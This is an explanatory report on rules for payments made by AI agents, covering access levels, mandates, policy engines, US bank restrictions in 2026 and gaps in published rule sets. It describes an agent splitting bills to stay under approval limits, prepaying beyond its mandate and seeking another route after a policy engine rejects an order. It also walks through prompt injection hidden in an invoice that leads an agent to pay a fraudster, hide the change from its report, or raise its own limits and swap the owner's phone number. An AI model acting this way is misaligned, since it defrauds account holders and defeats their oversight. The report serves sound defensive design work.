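# Rules for payments made by AI agents: amount limits, payee checks, escalation and human confirmation

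## How an AI agent moves money and how it can go wrong

An AI agent is software built on a language model that chooses and carries out actions through tools such as a web browser, an email account or a connection to a bank. A payment is agent-initiated if an agent issues the order for it, whether or not a person approves it first. Firms have automated payments for decades, but a standing order only repeats a decision that a person already made. According to *Is 2026 the Year of Agentic Payments?*, by Klungness, Rosenthal and colleagues at the US law firm Fenwick, an agent differs because it gets a goal from its user and decides for itself which actions serve that goal.

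The account holder, the person or firm whose money the agent moves, therefore needs a way to limit those decisions. Banks, fintechs and businesses set rules on how much the agent may send, to whom, and when a person must decide. It is hard to say how well these rules prevent harmful transfers, because there are few tests on agents, mostly simulations, and the plentiful data on ordinary payment fraud describe people.

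### One payment from start to finish

Suppose, for example, that a small design studio owes its printer 480 dollars. The owner has told an agent to pay suppliers' invoices as they fall due, and has recorded what the agent may pay for, whom it may pay, the maximum amount and when the permission ends. This recorded instruction is the mandate.

The printer's invoice arrives by email as a PDF. The agent reads the printer's name, account number, amount, due date and invoice number from it and fills in a payment order, which instructs a bank to move a stated sum from one account to another. The order lists the two accounts, a payee name, an amount, a currency, a date and a reference line. It normally leaves out the email and the agent's reasons for thinking the payment was right, which limits what any rule on payments can do.

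Next the bank checks who sent the order. This step, called authentication, uses a password, a code on a phone, a fingerprint or a cryptographic key. EU and UK law requires strong customer authentication, meaning two independent factors, for most electronic payments, with listed exemptions. An agent complicates this step because a correct password only proves that the sender has the password. If the owner gave it to the agent, the check succeeds without showing whether a person or a program entered it.

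Authorisation is the decision to let a particular payment go ahead. The account holder has to consent, and the bank has to be satisfied about the balance, its own limits and the risk of fraud. When a person pays, consent and authentication happen within the same few seconds, so people rarely distinguish them. When an agent pays, the owner may have consented weeks earlier, when writing the mandate, and may never have seen the invoice.

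US law has not settled what follows from that. Regulation E, the federal rule protecting consumers' electronic transfers from deposit accounts, turns on whether the consumer authorised the transfer. Klungness and colleagues call it unresolved whether giving an agent access to an account meets that requirement, and they add that the rule leaves open what happens when the agent violates its instructions. (The studio, being a business, would fall outside Regulation E anyway.)

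Last comes settlement. The banks pay each other, and the printer's bank credits 480 dollars to the printer.

### Which payments the account holder can undo

Suppose the 480 dollars went to the wrong account. The owner's chances of getting them back depend heavily on the type of payment.

| Payment type | When the payee gets the money | What the account holder can do afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Card | Approval takes seconds, settlement usually one to three days | Dispute the charge through the card issuer, commonly for about 120 days |
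| Batch bank transfer (US ACH credit) | Same day to a couple of business days | Request a reversal within five banking days, for a short list of errors such as a duplicate or a wrong amount |
| Wire transfer | Usually the same day | Ask the payee's bank to return the money, which normally needs the payee's agreement |
| Instant payment | Seconds | Make the same request, by which time the payee may have moved the money on |
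| Stablecoin transfer | Seconds to minutes | Ask the recipient |

A card payment is a pull payment, meaning the merchant requests the money and the card issuer approves the request. The card network's rules let the cardholder dispute the payment later. In a chargeback, as The Business Times' *人工智能在支付领域的价值何在？* explains, the cardholder asks the bank to reverse a transaction with a merchant, but a refund is not guaranteed. The same article, which is partner content, gives figures from the payment company Ant International for ordinary payments: merchants using its dispute software win 41.8% of disputes on average, against 24.5% for merchants without it. An agent's purchase may be harder to dispute, since the owner gave the agent the card and the merchant may have delivered exactly what the agent ordered. Klungness and colleagues warn that consumers contesting such purchases could lack the usual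 dispute rights.

In a push payment, the sender starts the transfer, so there is no merchant request to dispute. Klungness and colleagues treat this as characteristic of crypto payments, but wires and instant bank payments work the same way. A stablecoin is a digital token that its issuer aims to keep at a fixed value, usually one dollar. It moves on a blockchain, a shared ledger that no single bank runs. Once the ledger has confirmed a transfer, no bank can reverse it. Some issuers can freeze tokens at a given address, which stops a thief from spending them but doesn't by itself return them.

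According to PYMNTS's *Mastercard Says Cards Will Power the Prompt Economy*, Mastercard managers told investors in July 2026 that agents will rely on cards, partly because of dispute rights, and that stablecoins still lack protections. Mastercard has an obvious interest in saying so, but card payments are easier to reverse. If a control fails on a card payment, the studio still has a chance to recover the money, whereas a control on an instant or stablecoin payment has to work before the order is sent.

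### Four ways for an agent to reach the money

The crudest way to let an agent move money is to give it the account holder's own login. The agent then uses the bank's website as the owner would and can do whatever the owner can do there. Besides making the intended payment, it can usually add payees and read years of statements. The bank may be unable to tell the agent from the owner. Some US banks restrict this kind of access.

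A permissioned bank interface lets an agent use an account without the owner's password. The owner logs in at the bank and consents to specific powers, such as viewing balances or starting payments, and the bank issues an access credential limited to those powers. The owner can cancel the credential without changing the password. The bank also knows that a third party is connecting, so it can apply separate rules to that access.

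To buy from merchants that take cards, the agent can hold a card token, a substitute number that the card network maps back to the real card. The network can tie a token to one agent or one merchant, so a thief who copies it gains little. PYMNTS's *Mastercard Backs Tokenized Card Payments for Agentic Commerce* (2026) reports that Mastercard wants agents to use tokens of the card the consumer already chose, which would preserve the rewards and controls attached to that account. According to the trade publication The Paypers, Mastercard's Agent Pay product verifies that the buyer authorised the agent, and both the merchant and the card issuer know that an agent is involved. An older alternative is the virtual card number, which an issuer can create for a single purchase. Mastercard declines to back it for agents and calls it a bridge towards full tokenisation. Mastercard also has a commercial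 reason to prefer tokens, because it expects to charge for new uses of them.

The owner can instead put a fixed sum into a separate wallet and give the agent access to no other money. If the wallet holds 500 dollars and has no credit line, the agent can lose at most 500 dollars. Developers often do this with stablecoins through x402, a protocol from the crypto exchange Coinbase that lets software pay for a service without a person confirming each payment. wallstreet-online's *KI-Agenten wickeln 138 Millionen Krypto-Transaktionen ab*, citing the blockchain-analysis firm Chainalysis, reports that the median time between a wallet's first funding and its first x402 payment fell from 73 days in late 2025 to 18 minutes in the third quarter of 2026. Developers now seem to open wallets specifically to make x402 payments.

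A wallet caps the loss but doesn't make any single payment more likely to be correct. Klungness and colleagues point out that a US platform may need money transmitter licences if it holds the wallet's keys or can pause and redirect payments. Building in strong controls over payments may therefore expose a provider to more regulation.

### Four kinds of harmful transfer

It helps to sort harmful transfers by what set them off, since the same 480 dollars can go astray for quite different reasons.

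**The agent makes a mistake.** It reads 480 as 4,800, pays an invoice twice, or confuses two suppliers with similar names. Nobody has attacked it, and it is trying to do what its owner wants. These mistakes can be large. Caixin's *AI Agents Ignite Global Battle for the Future of Payments* (2026) reports that a trading agent built by an OpenAI engineer lost its session memory, misread a post and sent a stranger more than $450,000 in crypto tokens.

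**An outsider manipulates the agent.** A forged invoice may fool an agent just as it fools a bookkeeper. Language models are also vulnerable to prompt injection, in which someone plants text in material that the agent reads and the agent treats it as an instruction. This works because the model receives the owner's instruction, the email and the words inside the PDF all as text, and nothing in that text reliably separates instructions from other content. For example, someone could hide an instruction in the printer's invoice, in white type on a white page, to pay a different account and leave the change out of the agent's report. The model may comply. Developers train models to resist such text, with partial success.

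Authentication succeeds in this case without a stolen password, because the order really does come from the owner's agent. The Paypers' *International launches AI-native financial stack* describes a guarantee from Ant International that refunds losses from such agent-specific risks, including prompt injection and misinterpreted intent. The guarantee doesn't show how often either one happens.

**The agent exceeds its mandate.** It does something the owner did not permit, even though it has the facts right and no outsider is involved. For example, an agent asked to pay a printer's invoice also prepays next year's printing because the printer offers a discount. Or it splits a large bill into several payments, each below the amount that requires approval.

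**A fraudster deceives the account holder, and the agent makes the payment.** The fraudster phones the studio, poses as the printer and gives the owner new bank details. The owner passes them to the agent, which pays promptly. This is an authorised push payment scam, in which a fraudster deceives an account holder into approving a payment. Such scams long predate AI agents. The agent has worked as intended, but it may have removed the moment at the payment screen when the owner might have had second thoughts.

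These categories overlap in practice. An agent under prompt injection will usually also exceed its mandate, and someone who thinks the stranger's post was meant to trick the trading agent might classify its loss as manipulation.

### What a rule can tell from the payment data

A policy rule is a machine-readable condition on a payment. A policy engine applies the rules after the agent has filled in the order and before the payment executes. The engine is ordinary deterministic software, separate from the model. It allows the order, denies it, or escalates it, which means the order waits for a person's decision.

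The studio's rules might allow payments of up to 500 dollars to suppliers on an allowlist (the list of payees the agent may pay) if nobody has already paid the same invoice number. The 480-dollar order meets these conditions, so the engine allows it. If the hard limit is 2,000 dollars, the engine denies an order for 4,800 dollars. A 480-dollar order to a new account number in the printer's name could be fraud, or the printer may have changed banks, so the engine escalates it.

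In *Secure Autonomous Agent Payments*, Acharya (2025) proposes writing such conditions into a blockchain wallet. In one example, the user signs a mandate for up to three units of an item, at $100 each, from one named vendor before a set date, and the wallet's code rejects any purchase outside those terms. In another, the agent may spend $10 in stablecoin a day on cloud services, and the user must manually approve anything beyond that. Acharya argues for the design by reasoning through possible attacks and reports no trial of it. Its main limit, which he concedes, is that an agent can still behave badly within its permitted scope.

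Of the four kinds of harm, a rule that uses only payment data can reliably detect only a breach of the mandate, and only where the mandate consists of amounts, dates, counts and lists of payees. It can't enforce "Buy nothing we don't need", because a payment order doesn't record whether a purchase is needed. It can also detect a bill split into several payments, but only if the engine adds up earlier payments instead of checking each one alone.

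Payment rules catch errors and manipulation only when the resulting payment exceeds an amount limit or goes to a payee who isn't allowed. They stop an agent from paying a bill it misread as 4,800 dollars, but not from sending 480 dollars to the wrong supplier when both suppliers are on the allowlist. An allowlist blocks an injected instruction to pay an unknown account, but not one that adds 15 dollars to a genuine supplier's bill.

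The hardest case is when a fraudster deceives the account holder. The account holder then wants the payment to go through and will add the fraudster's account to the allowlist if prompted. A rule can flag a new payee, but it will also flag every honest supplier the first time they are paid. Escalation also helps little, because the fraudster has already convinced the person who is asked to confirm the payment.

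Harmful transfers differ from unpermitted transfers, which are executed payments that the policy rules did not allow. A perfect policy engine would prevent every unpermitted transfer but still let through harmful ones that the rules allow.

### How much agents pay today

On Mastercard's earnings call for the third quarter of 2026, chief executive Michael Miebach said that payments by AI agents were in their "early days" and that the numbers were not yet significant overall but were rising week on week, as The Paypers reports. Visa had nearly 50 AI partners in production in October and expected that number to double in the coming months, according to PYMNTS's *Visa Credentials Reach 5.2 Billion as Network Expands Into Agentic Commerce* (2026). This figure counts companies, so it does not show how many payments agents make. For scale, dpa-AFX's *Visa Q4 Profit Rises* (2026) puts Visa's transactions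 of all kinds at 74.2 billion in the quarter to September.

Agent payments appear to be more common in China. Alipay, the payment service, announced in February 2026 that its AI Pay had passed 120 million transactions in one week. That week was probably a peak. Caixin reported more than 200 million transactions over the Chinese New Year holiday, and FashionUnited's *Alipay introduces artificial intelligence payment infrastructure* puts the total at 300 million by late May. That leaves only about 100 million for the rest of the time since the 2025 launch. AI Pay also asks the user to confirm, so an agent prepares these purchases and a person approves them.

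AI agents make many payments on blockchains, but most are very small. Grigera Naón (2026), in *AI agents are on a shopping spree*, reported Chainalysis's figure of more than 138 million agent payments on Base, a blockchain associated with Coinbase. According to wallstreet-online, more than 87% of them were for ten cents or less. A month earlier, 채 (2026), in *코인베이스, AI 에이전트 결제 1억7600만 건인데 거래액은 7300만 달러 그쳐*, had put Coinbase's agent payments at 176 million, worth $73 million in total, or about 41 cents on average. The two counts differ, possibly because they cover different blockchains. If they describe similar payments, those of ten cents or less account for at most about $15 million of the $73 million, and most of the money moves in the small share of larger payments.

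The studio's invoice differs from the Chinese purchases, which a person confirms, and from the typical blockchain payment, which is for less than ten cents. None of these counts has a separate category for bills of a few hundred dollars that an agent pays without a person's confirmation, so they don't show how often such payments go wrong.

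## Choosing what access the agent gets

The design studio has to decide what the agent can do in the account before it writes any rules about amounts or payees. This choice matters more than most later rules, because an agent without permission to send money can't send it to the wrong place, even if someone hides instructions in an invoice.

### Four levels of access

At the lowest level, the agent can only read balances and past transactions. It can tell the owner that 480 dollars is due to the printer on Friday and that the account covers it, and the owner then logs in and pays. The agent can't make transfers, but it can still give bad advice. If it mistakes a forged invoice for a real one, it may pass the forged account number to the owner, who types it in. In The Daily Upside's *Why Some Banks Are Blocking AI Access*, Mike Wilson, who runs Hamachi.ai, also warns that an agent could leak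 a client's data, which could then go anywhere. A leaked statement would show whom the studio pays, how much and when, which would help a fraudster forge next month's invoice.

Read access is already common. Meta launched a personal agent called Muse in September 2026, and the data company Plaid connects it to more than 12,000 US financial institutions and apps. According to World Journal's *AI幫你自動搬錢賺高利息 新型「銀行擠兌」要來了*, Plaid's announcement covers viewing balances, transactions, investments and mortgages but doesn't mention moving money. Such access can expire. Empower's *Chase Consent Duration Changes* lists six months, one year and always as the options Chase customers may see when they connect an account.

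One level up, the agent prepares a payment and a person sends it. The owner no longer has to copy account numbers from PDFs, and can stop any error they notice. However, someone must be available for every payment, so a bill that falls due during the owner's holiday goes unpaid. The bank also has to treat drafting and sending as separate permissions. Many business accounts already do this for staff, with one employee entering a payment and another releasing it. If the agent can also send payments, it can skip the owner's review.

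At the third level, the agent pays without asking, but from a separate balance. Muse works roughly this way in shops. It pays through a wallet from the payment company Stripe, with a one-time card that hides the user's real card details, according to Business Standard's *Why AI agents need an identity layer to act safely*. A prepaid wallet caps the loss, but it ties up cash and needs refilling. If the studio puts in 500 dollars and has only 20 left after paying the printer, the next supplier has to wait. Automatic refills avoid the wait but remove most of the protection, because the agent can then empty the main account 500 dollars at a time. The owner should make the refills, or the bank should cap how much can flow into the wallet each month.

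The highest level of access lets the agent pay from the main account. The agent can then handle rent, tax and payroll, or move idle cash to a savings account. Only the studio's rules protect the full balance and any overdraft.

For a studio with a dozen supplier bills a month, having the agent prepare payments for approval probably gives most of the benefit, since approving them takes a few minutes. A separate balance makes more sense for frequent small purchases, where approving each one would take more attention than the purchase is worth.

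### Why a shared password defeats later controls

Suppose the studio wants its bank to hold the agent to 500 dollars per payment. The bank can apply that limit only if it can tell which orders come from the agent, and it can't if the agent and the owner share a password. The agent then has no limits of its own and no separate audit trail, according to a legal update by the law firm Hunton in the National Law Review (2026). If the owner can send 10,000 dollars a day, so can the agent, and the bank's log doesn't show which of them sent a given payment. Hunton also says that this kind of access defeats multi-factor authentication by design. A customer who shares the password can pass on the login code too.

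The studio's own rules also fail if the agent has the bank password. A policy engine checks only the orders that pass through it, and the agent can bypass it by entering the payment on the bank's website. This can happen without an attack, since an agent pursuing a goal may look for another way to make the payment after the engine rejects its first order.

A banking industry source told Reuters that banks typically spot and block transactions by agents using customer credentials, according to Gulf News' *Major US banks block AI agents from accessing customer accounts*. A bank can look for an unfamiliar device, for example, or for clicks that come too fast. These signs suggest that software is at work, but the bank can't tell from them what the owner allowed it to do. The bank can therefore block the session or let it continue, but it has no basis for applying a 500-dollar limit.

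Meta says that passwords are kept in secure storage, where Muse can't see them. Financial Express' *Meta Muse* (2026) also describes a separate component, Sentinel, that checks requests against the user's permissions before Muse makes a purchase or sends an email. These measures make it harder to steal the password and may stop some bad payments, but they don't limit what a logged-in session can do at the bank. The bank has no control over Sentinel's rules, and the customer has to trust that Meta's software works. Within two weeks of Muse's launch, the security researcher Patrick Wardle disclosed a serious vulnerability in its Mac version involving an unencrypted setting in its local files.

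### What US banks restricted in October and November 2026

The launch of Muse appears to have prompted the largest US banks to act. On 14 October Rick Wurster, chief executive of the broker Charles Schwab, told analysts that it was blocking unauthorised agents that log in for clients. Pan (2026), in *Charles Schwab, JPMorgan Restrict Third-Party AI Agents Over Security Risk*, reports that he objected to outside agents working inside Schwab's systems without Schwab's controls. The same day, Bank of America said that a person should approve money leaving an account, and that it would limit agents until it had worked out who is liable for payments they authorise (The Paypers, 2026). PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won’t Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* adds that authorised connectors can still read balances. The news site Axios revealed Morgan Stanley's block on 22 October. IBTimes UK's *Unauthorized AI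 Agents Are Already Inside Bank Accounts* reports that, according to a spokesperson, the bank had not seen rogue agents on its platforms.

| Institution | Date in 2026 | What it blocks | What stays open | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan Chase | 13 October | Outside agents acting inside customer accounts, including logins with the customer's credentials | Read-only data through providers such as Plaid | National Law Review |
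| Charles Schwab | 14 October | Unauthorised agents that log in for clients | A planned connection for balances and research, without power to move money | Pan |
| Bank of America | 14 October | Agents' access to consumer deposits, in part; it wants a person to approve outgoing money | Reading balances through authorised connectors | The Paypers, PYMNTS |
| Citi | 16 October | Agents that log in to accounts or transact directly on its digital platforms | Limited read-only access through certain open banking providers | National Law Review |
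| Morgan Stanley | 22 October (press reports) | Third-party agents on its platforms | No exception reported | IBTimes UK |

Schwab's planned connection uses the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for linking AI applications to outside tools and data. Schwab has to make the connection read-only through the permissions it grants, because the protocol doesn't do that itself.

Wells Fargo's terms from 24 November let customers use AI agents at their own risk. Citi, PNC and Citizens also changed their terms in November to make customers responsible for what their agents do.

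The only published count of blocked attempts comes from Schwab. According to Digital Trends' *US banks want to block AI agents from moving your money*, Wurster put it at ten to twenty a week for major agents, a small number for a firm with 13.3 trillion dollars in client assets. In Hindustan Times' *Major US banks take steps after report*, he attributes the low number to people not using agents that way in their financial lives. The count leaves out any agent that Schwab mistook for a client. It also includes attempts that clients wanted, so it doesn't measure prevented thefts.

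Axios reported that some agents had contacted bank call centres or appeared to act beyond their users' instructions, but IBTimes UK's *US Banks Block AI Agents From Customer Accounts* cautions that the reports do not establish widespread unauthorised transfers or customer losses. An industry source told Reuters that activity isn't automatically unauthorised if the account holder chose to share the login. The banks acted as a precaution, and nobody has published loss figures from before and after the blocks to show how much harm they prevent.

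### Security or cheap deposits

The banks say they are protecting customers, but they also have a financial reason to keep agents from moving money. On 27 September Torsten Sløk, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, warned that agents could soon move household cash out of checking accounts, which pay 0.1% on average, into accounts that pay between 3.3% and 5%. At those rates, 10,000 dollars earns 10 dollars a year in a checking account and 330 to 500 dollars in the higher-paying accounts.

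According to The Paypers, JPMorgan Chase, Bank of America and Wells Fargo together hold 1.6 trillion dollars in deposits that pay no interest. Under the estimate given with this warning, paying 3% on all of these deposits would cost the banks roughly 47 billion dollars a year, close to half their combined annual earnings.

That is more an upper bound than a forecast, because it assumes that all of those dollars start to earn 3%. A banker with 40 years' experience points out in Gulf News' *Could AI help customers earn more from their bank cash?* (2026) that households need much of their cash for bills, and businesses need it for payroll and suppliers. Bankers also disagree about the threat. Wells Fargo's chief executive, Charlie Scharf, called it "completely overdone", because customers can already move to a higher rate online quickly. A Bank of America analyst, Ebrahim Poonawala, told clients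 that it was a real threat to the industry's interest margins, according to Parkiet's *Agenci AI mogą znajdować klientom lepsze od bankowych depozyty*. Scharf is right that customers can already move their money, but few do, and an agent would look for a better rate every day.

The argument over access is older than AI agents. In 2019, Bloomberg's *JPMorgan's Clampdown on Data Puts Silicon Valley Apps on Alert* described banks pressing budgeting apps to stop using customers' passwords and to connect through bank-controlled interfaces instead. The banks cited the risk of hacked passwords. One founder, whose app disputed bank fees for its users, feared that the banks' interfaces would prevent it from doing this.

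The blocks alone make it hard to tell the two motives apart, because either would lead a bank to allow reading and forbid transfers. JPMorgan is building its own cash-sweeping tool, Smart Cash, while keeping outsiders out, which fits the commercial motive. Wells Fargo is one of the three banks in the $47 billion sum but didn't impose an outright block, which suggests that deposits aren't the whole explanation. Sharing passwords is also a real security problem, whatever else the banks want.

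Once agents can identify themselves reliably, it will be easier to tell whether banks restrict them for security reasons. Moving money to a customer's own savings account at another bank carries less risk of theft than paying a stranger. If a bank lets identified agents pay suppliers but still forbids them to move savings, security will be a poor explanation for the ban.

### The agent makers' replies and the open-banking rule

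Meta's main reply is the Personal Agent Protocol, or Poppy, an open standard it published with the customer-service company Sierra. Under Poppy, an agent tells a business that it is an agent, and the customer chooses whether it may view the account, make changes or both. PYMNTS's *Meta and Sierra's Poppy Lets Customers Set Limits for AI Agents* reports that OpenAI, Visa and 33 others have joined as design partners. Poppy would give banks a basis for setting limits on agents. But permission to "make changes" is too broad for a bank account if it covers both paying the printer and replacing the owner's phone number.

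Other AI companies have accepted read-only access for now. Google has added a read-only feature for analysing spending, and Anthropic launched a similar tool in November, according to TechRadar's *Major US banks crack down on AI agent use by customers*. The technology investor David Sacks, quoted in The Blaze's *Banks warn customers* (2026), calls read-only access a sensible interim step but wants banks to support agents that their customers direct. He points to American Express, whose authorised connection in Muse lets users grant, limit and revoke access. He concedes that full access with the user's own credentials is a different category of risk.

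US law doesn't yet settle whether banks must open such a route. Section 1033 of the Dodd-Frank Act gives consumers a right to their financial data. In October 2024 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) issued a rule requiring banks to share that data with authorised third parties, through dedicated interfaces and without charging fees. Bank trade groups sued the same day, and a federal court in Kentucky barred the bureau from enforcing the rule. The first compliance date, 1 April 2026, passed without effect.

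The bureau is now rewriting the rule. In August 2026 it sent a new proposal to the White House office that reviews regulations (Mondaq, *CFPB Sends New Section 1033 “Open Banking” Proposal To OIRA For Review*, 2026), but it had not published the text by early November. Two of the open questions directly affect agents: who counts as a consumer's authorised representative, and whether banks may charge for access. Experts expect either banks or fintechs to sue, depending on the fees (Berry, *CFPB's open-banking plan likely to ignite new legal battle*, 2026).

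Even a rule that survived in court might not let agents make payments. Mondaq's *Open Banking Regulation In 2026* (2026) explains that the 2024 version of the rule makes banks share enough information for a third party to start a payment, but leaves what happens afterwards to other rules. The 2024 version also covers only consumer credit cards and accounts under Regulation E, so it doesn't cover the studio's. The United Arab Emirates has gone further. Under its open-finance scheme, AlTareq, regulated providers can start payments with the customer's explicit permission, the bank executes them, and the customer can pause or withdraw consent.

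### Account changes that undo the other rules

Some of the most dangerous actions an agent can take in an account change its settings without moving any money. Suppose that the studio allows payments of up to 500 dollars to listed suppliers and has the bank text the owner a code for anything larger. Text hidden in an invoice then leads the agent to add a new payee to the allowlist, raise the limit to 5,000 dollars and replace the owner's phone number with the fraudster's. A policy engine that examines only payments doesn't check these changes. When the agent then orders a payment of 4,800 dollars to the new payee, the order satisfies all the altered rules.

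The phone number matters most because many other protections depend on it. JPMorgan Chase's *Digital Services Agreement* (March 2026) allows the bank to send alerts to the phone number or email address it has on record, so anyone who changes those details may receive the warnings meant for the owner. A changed password can lock the owner out just when they need to cancel the agent's access.

The agent's credential should not allow it to add payees, raise limits, change contact details or passwords, turn off alerts or widen its own permissions. It is better to deny most of these requests than to escalate them, because an owner who gets used to approving agents' requests may approve a change of phone number as readily as a routine bill. Businesses will most often need an exception for new payees, which the agent can propose and the owner can add through a login the agent doesn't have. When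 contact details change, the bank should notify both the old and new numbers and hold larger payments for a day or so afterwards.

Letting an agent tighten payment controls is safer than letting it loosen them. An agent that may freeze a card or lower a limit could react to suspected fraud while the owner is asleep. It could also freeze the card by mistake and leave the rent unpaid, but the owner can reverse a freeze.

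These restrictions have to cover every route to the same change. Blocking a new number or a higher limit on the website achieves little if the agent can phone the call centre, pose as the owner and ask for it there. Email is easier to overlook. The studio's agent reads the owner's inbox to find invoices, and if the bank sends password-reset links or login codes to that inbox, the agent can get into the account without being given the password. A separate address for invoices prevents this, as long as the bank's security messages go to an inbox and a phone that the agent can't read.

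## Turning the account holder's instruction into rules

Once the agent's access is settled, the studio's owner still has to tell it which payments to make. The owner would most naturally say "pay my usual suppliers", which a bookkeeper who had worked there for a year could act on. But a policy engine can only compare the fields of a payment order with fixed values, so someone has to write down the accounts, sums and dates that the owner has in mind.

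### From a sentence to a mandate

For the studio, the result might look like this:

| Field | What the mandate records | What the policy rule does |
|---|---|---|
| Payee | Nine suppliers, each with an account number | Escalates a payment to any other account |
| Amount | Up to 500 a bill without asking, never more than 2,000 | Allows up to 500, escalates up to 2,000, denies anything above |
| Currency | US dollars | Escalates any other currency |
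| Purpose | "Printing, materials and services for client work" | Has no exact test |
| Expiry | 31 March 2027 | Denies payments after that date |
| Revocation | The owner can cancel at any time in the bank's app | Checks before every payment whether the owner has cancelled |

Even the payee row needs some judgement, and the owner has to review the names on the allowlist by hand. Copying every account the studio paid in the past year is the quickest way to fill the list, but it would let in a caterer hired once, a supplier the owner has since dropped and any fraudster who got paid, and would leave out the courier who starts next week.

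Purpose is much harder to translate into rules, though an engine can approximate it. On card payments it can check the merchant category code, which groups merchants by trade, but a printer has the same code whether it prints a client's brochure or wedding invitations. Requiring a purchase order works better. If the owner records an order for 480 dollars of brochures, and the agent can't create such records itself, the engine can compare the invoice with the order and escalate any bill that has none. Accounts departments have long done this with paper invoices. The comparison confirms that the owner ordered brochures, but not that the printer used the right paper or did a decent job. It also can't be made if a studio orders by phone and keeps no record of the order.

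Owners also leave some things out of their instructions. *Authorizing Agentic Payments*, a guide by the US law firm Goodwin, advises providers to state how much discretion the agent has over conditions the user didn't specify. For the studio, this could be a one-line rule that the agent must ask if the invoice includes a charge that the order doesn't mention.

Larger firms need more fields. In *Provable Authority*, Blackburn, Hines and colleagues (2026) describe a record of delegated authority designed by their company, ChainIT. Besides the fields above, the record shows who granted the authority, which kinds of payment it covers, and whether the agent may pass it on to another agent.

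Changing a mandate's limit can also let an agent overspend. The payment provider Dakota used to require customers to cancel a mandate and create a new one to change its limit. The new mandate started with nothing spent, so the agent silently received a fresh budget. Suppose an agent has spent 9,000 of a monthly 10,000 and the customer raises the limit to 20,000. Under the old method, the agent could spend another 20,000, for a total of 29,000 that month. Dakota now adds a new version to the existing mandate and carries over the amount already spent, which leaves 11,000.

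### Five payments through a published rule set

A mandate that looks complete can still produce rules with gaps. Mavračić (2025), in *Policy Cards*, offers a good case to test, because the paper prints rules with actual thresholds. A policy card is a structured file that lists what an agent may do in one particular deployment, in a form that software can apply and auditors can compare between versions. One of the examples covers an agent that makes UK Faster Payments, which are near-instant bank transfers in pounds. It has three printed rules:

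- Allow the payment if the identity check has passed, the risk score is below 0.70, the device trust level is at least 0.5, there is no sanctions hit, the amount is at most £2,000, and the customer has paid this payee before.
- Escalate it if any one of these is true: the risk score is 0.70 or more; the payee is new and the amount is £1,000 or more; device trust is below 0.5; the location doesn't match; or the payee's screening score is at least 0.6 but below 0.8.
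- Deny it if the identity check hasn't passed, there is a sanctions hit, the payee's account has a flag as a mule account (one that criminals use to pass on stolen money), or a tamper check has failed.

In four example payments, the identity check has passed, the risk score is low, the device is trusted and no flags are set. A fifth is the same as the first, but with a location mismatch.

| Payment | Allow rule | Escalate rule | Deny rule | Outcome |
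|---|---|---|---|---|
| £300 to a known payee | Matches | No match | No match | Allowed |
| £1,500 to a new payee | No match | Matches | No match | Escalated |
| £400 to a new payee | No match | No match | No match | Undefined |
| £5,000 to a known payee | No match | No match | No match | Undefined |
| £300 to a known payee, location mismatch | Matches | Matches | No match | Contradictory |

The £400 payment fails the allow rule because the payee is new, and it is too small for the escalate rule. The £5,000 payment exceeds the allow rule's limit, and the escalate rule has no amount threshold for known payees. Any customer who pays a new plumber or a large tax bill will produce one of these cases.

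The contradiction arises because the allow rule doesn't test location. It doesn't test the mule flag either, so a £300 payment to a known payee whose account now has that flag matches both allow and deny. An engine that checks the rules in the order the paper prints them and stops at the first match would send the money.

Mavračić prints only selected rules, and the full card or the software that applies it may settle these cases, so the example shows only what would happen if a bank copied the three rules as they stand. The paper discusses precedence only for conflicts between ethical obligations and other goals. It describes a validator, a program that checks each card for errors such as an outcome other than allow, deny or escalate, or an end date before the start date. None of the listed checks detects payments that match no rule, or that match two rules with different outcomes. The stress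 tests that Mavračić proposes, which use synthetic transactions, could find such payments if the testers include a £400 payment to a new payee.

### Why the default changes what a threshold means

A rule set needs a default, which is the outcome when no rule matches. In this example, the default determines what effect the printed amounts have.

If the default is to allow, the £2,000 limit in the allow rule has no effect. The £5,000 payment goes through, and so would one of £50,000.

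If the default is to deny, £2,000 becomes a hard limit for known payees. Oddly, the bank refuses a £400 payment to a new payee outright but holds a £1,500 payment to the same payee for a person who may approve it.

If the default is to escalate, a person decides on both payments, which is probably what most banks would want. But then every first payment waits for a person, whatever its size, and the £1,000 threshold for new payees does nothing. A bank that wants small first payments to go through has to add a fourth rule that allows them. (How high to set such thresholds is a separate question, which depends on how many payments a person can review properly.)

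The rule set also needs an order of precedence for payments that match several rules. The cautious order puts deny above escalate and escalate above allow. Under that order, a location mismatch refers the £300 payment to a person, and a mule flag blocks it. Some general-purpose policy languages already define which rules take precedence and what happens when no rule matches. In Cedar, which Amazon developed, a request that matches no rule is denied, and a single matching "forbid" rule overrides any number of "permit" rules. Cedar has no built-in outcome for "ask a person", so a bank would have to add one. Mavračić lists translation into Cedar and similar languages as future work.

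Missing data needs the same treatment as a missing rule. If the service that rates devices is down, the order arrives without a trust level, and the engine can't compare it with the 0.5 threshold. The safe choice is to treat a missing value as the riskier one. The escalate rule has a related weakness. It covers screening scores from 0.6 up to 0.8, presumably because a stronger match registers as a sanctions hit and leads to a denial. If the screening software doesn't set that flag, a payee with a score of 0.85 skips the review that a payee with 0.7 would get.

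### AESP's eight checks

Wang (2026), in *AESP*, builds the default into the engine. AESP, short for Agent Economic Sovereignty Protocol, is a design for agents that pay from crypto wallets. A policy in AESP is a set of conditions that the owner has signed. When the agent requests a payment, the engine runs eight checks in a fixed order:

1. Is the amount within the limit for one payment?
2. Is it within the permitted hours?
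3. Is the recipient's address on the allowlist, if there is one?
4. Is the payment on a permitted blockchain?
5. Does it use a permitted method?
6. If the policy requires review of the first payment, has the agent already paid successfully under this policy?
7. Will the remaining balance stay above the minimum?
8. Does the payment fit the daily, weekly and monthly budgets?

A payment that passes all eight checks goes ahead without human review. If it fails any of them, the engine tries the agent's next policy, and if no policy permits the payment, the owner has to review it. Under this system, the owner would therefore review the £400 and £5,000 payments that matched nothing in the banking example. The order of the checks doesn't affect the decision, because a payment has to pass all of them, but it does mean that the engine sets money aside from the budget only after the payment has passed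 the other seven.

AESP also handles currency more carefully than the printed banking rules, which compare an amount with 2,000 without naming a currency and rely on the card's scope to establish that both figures are in pounds. Wang ties each limit to one asset, and a payment in an asset without a stated limit doesn't pass.

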